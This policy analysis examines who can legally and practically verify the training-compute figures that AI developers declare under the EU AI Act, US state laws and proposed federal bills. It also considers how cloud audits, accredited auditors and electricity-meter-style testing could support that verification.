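| Limits on network speed | That a group of chips is not part of a larger ordinary training run | Moderate: changes to the network and regular inspection | High for TPU pods, whose internal links Google designs | High feasibility, under 1 year |
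| Fingerprints at the data center's boundary | That sampled data leaving the site came from declared work | High: all traffic passes through the device | Re-running the work may need the vendor's chips | Untested design |
| Re-running samples | That declared work gives the declared results | Very high: code, data and model enter a secure facility | Needs the vendor's chips and compiler, or an approximate conversion | Medium feasibility, 1 to 5 years |

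## Who has the legal right to check the operator's records?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on advanced AI give an outsider a general right to inspect a cloud company's records to check how much compute a customer used. The EU comes closest, because it requires AI developers to report when they cross a compute threshold and can demand documents that support their figures. The state laws use compute mainly to define which developers they cover.

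A law can require a developer to report how much compute a training run used, say 3 × 10^25 FLOP, without giving anyone the power to check that figure against the allocation logs.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also include the computation, training time and energy used in its technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

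The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate compute from hardware use or from the size of the model and its training data. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgment. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying false information.

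An expert with the training code could calculate how many operations the model should have needed and compare that with the declared figure. But these powers apply to the model's developer. If Anthropic trains a model on rented TPUs, the Commission can ask Anthropic for its invoices and utilization readings, but the same articles don't give it the same right against Google, the operator.

When Google trains Gemini, it is the developer, so the Commission can ask it directly for the allocation logs. The Commission therefore has the most legal power where the fewest outsiders can confirm the records. Google would still retrieve the logs itself and hand them over. The articles on information requests and model evaluations do not provide for inspectors to enter a data center or attach a meter.

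### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois followed with a similar law in July 2026.

All three state laws cover "frontier models", which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models that have more than $500 million in annual revenue face the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. KPMG's comparison lists no duty to file a compute total.

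Each developer therefore calculates for itself whether the law covers a model. A developer that estimated a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would not have to file anything for it, so the state would have no figure to question. One choice California faces in carrying out the law is which companies the rules should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year.

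The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's text in May, counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward the compute threshold. The earlier model that needed 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold after another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of such work, even if the developer did it months later in another company's cloud. The amendment does not specify whether repeated forward passes count.

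California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and a lawsuit could force a developer to produce its records. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that the developer had understated its compute. An employee might provide that reason, but the law's whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who assigns TPUs to jobs, and who might notice a false allocation record, could fall outside that group and have to rely on more general employment law.

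Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Under the May text, the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

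The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law's requirements for its safety framework, not how many operations it used. Only large frontier developers must hire an auditor, so a company that wrongly counted all its models as below 10^26 operations would not hire one who might find the mistake. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor of compute would need permission to run calculations on the raw logs there.

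| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | Compute measure | Who may inspect the underlying records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Developer | 10^25 FLOP; total in technical documentation | Commission can demand information from the developer |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer, on safety rather than compute totals | 10^26 operations, to decide who is covered | No routine audit; a lawsuit could reach the records |
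| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developer, on safety rather than compute totals | 10^26 operations, to decide who is covered | No routine audit |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Developer, on safety rather than compute totals | 10^26 operations, to decide who is covered | Independent auditor, for compliance with the safety framework |

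### Proposals in Washington

The US government briefly planned to get information about AI training from cloud companies. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, included the duties for cloud companies and developers described earlier. Heim and colleagues observed that the order lacked practical ways to gather evidence, such as random spot checks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

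Export controls could give the government a new way to regulate cloud companies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. They do limit some services. For example, an American company may need a license if it knows that its help with training a model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organization based in an arms-embargoed country. That test depends on the customer's purpose and the company's knowledge, so it does not require anyone to count operations.

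The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS, the agency that enforces export controls, regulate remote access to advanced chips when national security or foreign policy is at stake. The bill was still before Congress in July. If it passes, BIS would still have to decide which records cloud companies must keep and who could examine them. One precedent is a BIS program for approved foreign data centers, whose operators must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year. Those logs cover which chips are present, so calculating total compute would also require utilization or job records.

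*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills, which would regulate AI developers. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to do the testing.

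Evaluators who can test a model do not necessarily have access to the logs of the machines that trained it. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let a federal AI center require developers to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models." Computation is an obvious input to limit, and this could create a need for the logs, because an evaluator could not enforce a limit on computation without measuring it reliably.

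In early December the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November and were seeking comments on the legislative text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

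The White House's AI task force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor might ask how much computation a model used, but would need access to the operator's logs to check the answer.

### What existing cloud audits examine

Google Cloud and AWS already pay outside auditors to examine their systems. The best-known result is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm evaluates a company's controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A "Type 2" report assesses whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

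Of the five SOC 2 categories, processing integrity is the most relevant to metering because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Companies can leave it out, and AWS describes its SOC 2 report as covering the other four. A verifier would need to check the scope of Google's report before drawing any conclusion about Google's usage data.

A SOC 2 report can still help. If an auditor finds that only authorized staff can change a database of machine allocations, a verifier has more reason to trust that nobody altered the entries later. But the auditor could reach that finding without checking whether a TPU's utilization reading was correct. Even an auditor examining processing integrity would normally judge the system against the company's own specifications, so a badly defined metric could pass.

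Cloud revenue depends heavily on how much customers use, so the financial auditors of Alphabet and Amazon have reason to test how usage is converted into bills and reported revenue. For accelerators, that could include checking that invoices match the allocation log and the price. The auditors have little reason to check utilization, because a tenant pays the same for an idle chip as for a busy one.

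Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. A common rule of thumb is about 5 percent of pre-tax profit, or $5 billion for a company with $100 billion in profit. That is more than 150 times the estimated $32 million cost of renting a full Ironwood pod for 90 days. An error covering an entire frontier training run could therefore be too small to matter in a financial audit.

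Auditors of revenue also look especially for sales that never happened, by picking entries in the accounts and checking the evidence behind them. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold worries instead about computation that nobody recorded. To find it, an auditor would have to start with the machines and check whether each one's activity appears in the accounts. A revenue audit also wouldn't cover Google's training of Gemini on its own chips, because that involves no sale.

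### Accredited auditors

Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald proposed in March 2026 that BIS accredit private auditors to check compliance with export controls, but no such accreditation system exists yet. BIS has too few staff and too little money to do all the checking itself. Avellar and Grunewald think it would still fall short with the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. In their version, BIS would keep a list of approved auditors, who would file reports in a standard format that software could compare with licenses and shipping records.

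Accredited auditors could visit data centers, check chip serial numbers and review how a cloud company vets its customers. Their role in the compute provisioning audit is much smaller, because the cloud company does every calculation itself. An auditor who received only the totals and selected supporting documents could find arithmetic mistakes but could not tell if the company had left out a machine.

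The auditor would therefore need a right to choose which raw records to check. The 2,304 host computers in the full Ironwood pod produce 207,360 daily records over 90 days. If 1 percent of them were false, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The auditor would have to draw the sample from a list of physical machines, since a list of reported jobs would omit any hidden jobs.

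For each machine and day, the auditor could compare the allocation log with the health log, the power reading and the tenant's bill. These records should come directly from the systems that created them, because a spreadsheet prepared for the audit could repeat a false entry in every column. If Google runs all those systems, the auditor would also want a record from outside Google, such as readings from a sealed power meter. The Illinois bill's rules on conflicts of interest and payment would suit this work, since the cloud company would probably choose and pay the auditor.

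### What could be borrowed from electricity meters

An electricity company may own a household's meter, read it and send the bill, just as Google can own a TPU, collect its readings and charge the tenant. Customers can accept this because the electricity company does not have the final word on whether the meter is accurate. Under EU law, an independent body assesses a meter's design or the maker's quality system before the meter goes on sale. Seals show whether anyone has tampered with it. In Germany, anyone with a legitimate interest can have a public authority or state-approved test center test a meter.

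The right to a test would be the easiest to carry over to TPUs and Trainium. A law could let a regulator choose a machine without notice, run a program with a known number of operations and compare that number with the operator's reading. This would need no new hardware. Tenants could have the same right for the machines they rent, but the chips that train Gemini have no tenant, so the regulator would need the right to test those.

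A laboratory could approve the design of each chip generation. It would test the counters in every number format, at light and heavy loads, and approve a specific version of the firmware. EU rules require a meter's critical software to be identifiable and secured. Accelerator firmware changes more often than meter software, so the laboratory would have to retest any update that could affect the counters.

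Lawmakers would also have to define the unit of compute. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in every home, but an "operation" can be an 8-bit or a 16-bit calculation, and some laws do not specify whether repeated work counts. Without a shared definition, two laboratories could test the same chip correctly and approve different totals.

Physical seals would work on server power meters and equipment cabinets, but a counter inside a chip would need a digital signature instead, and Google or Amazon would probably control the signing key. EU rules also forbid resetting a utility meter's running total while the meter is in use. Google's standard TPU metrics have no running total of operations to protect, so Google would have to add one.

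The verifier would need job records as well as a counter, even if the counter were approved, sealed and tested like an electricity meter. A household's electricity bill depends on total use, whatever the electricity was for, but a compute threshold applies to the training of a particular model.
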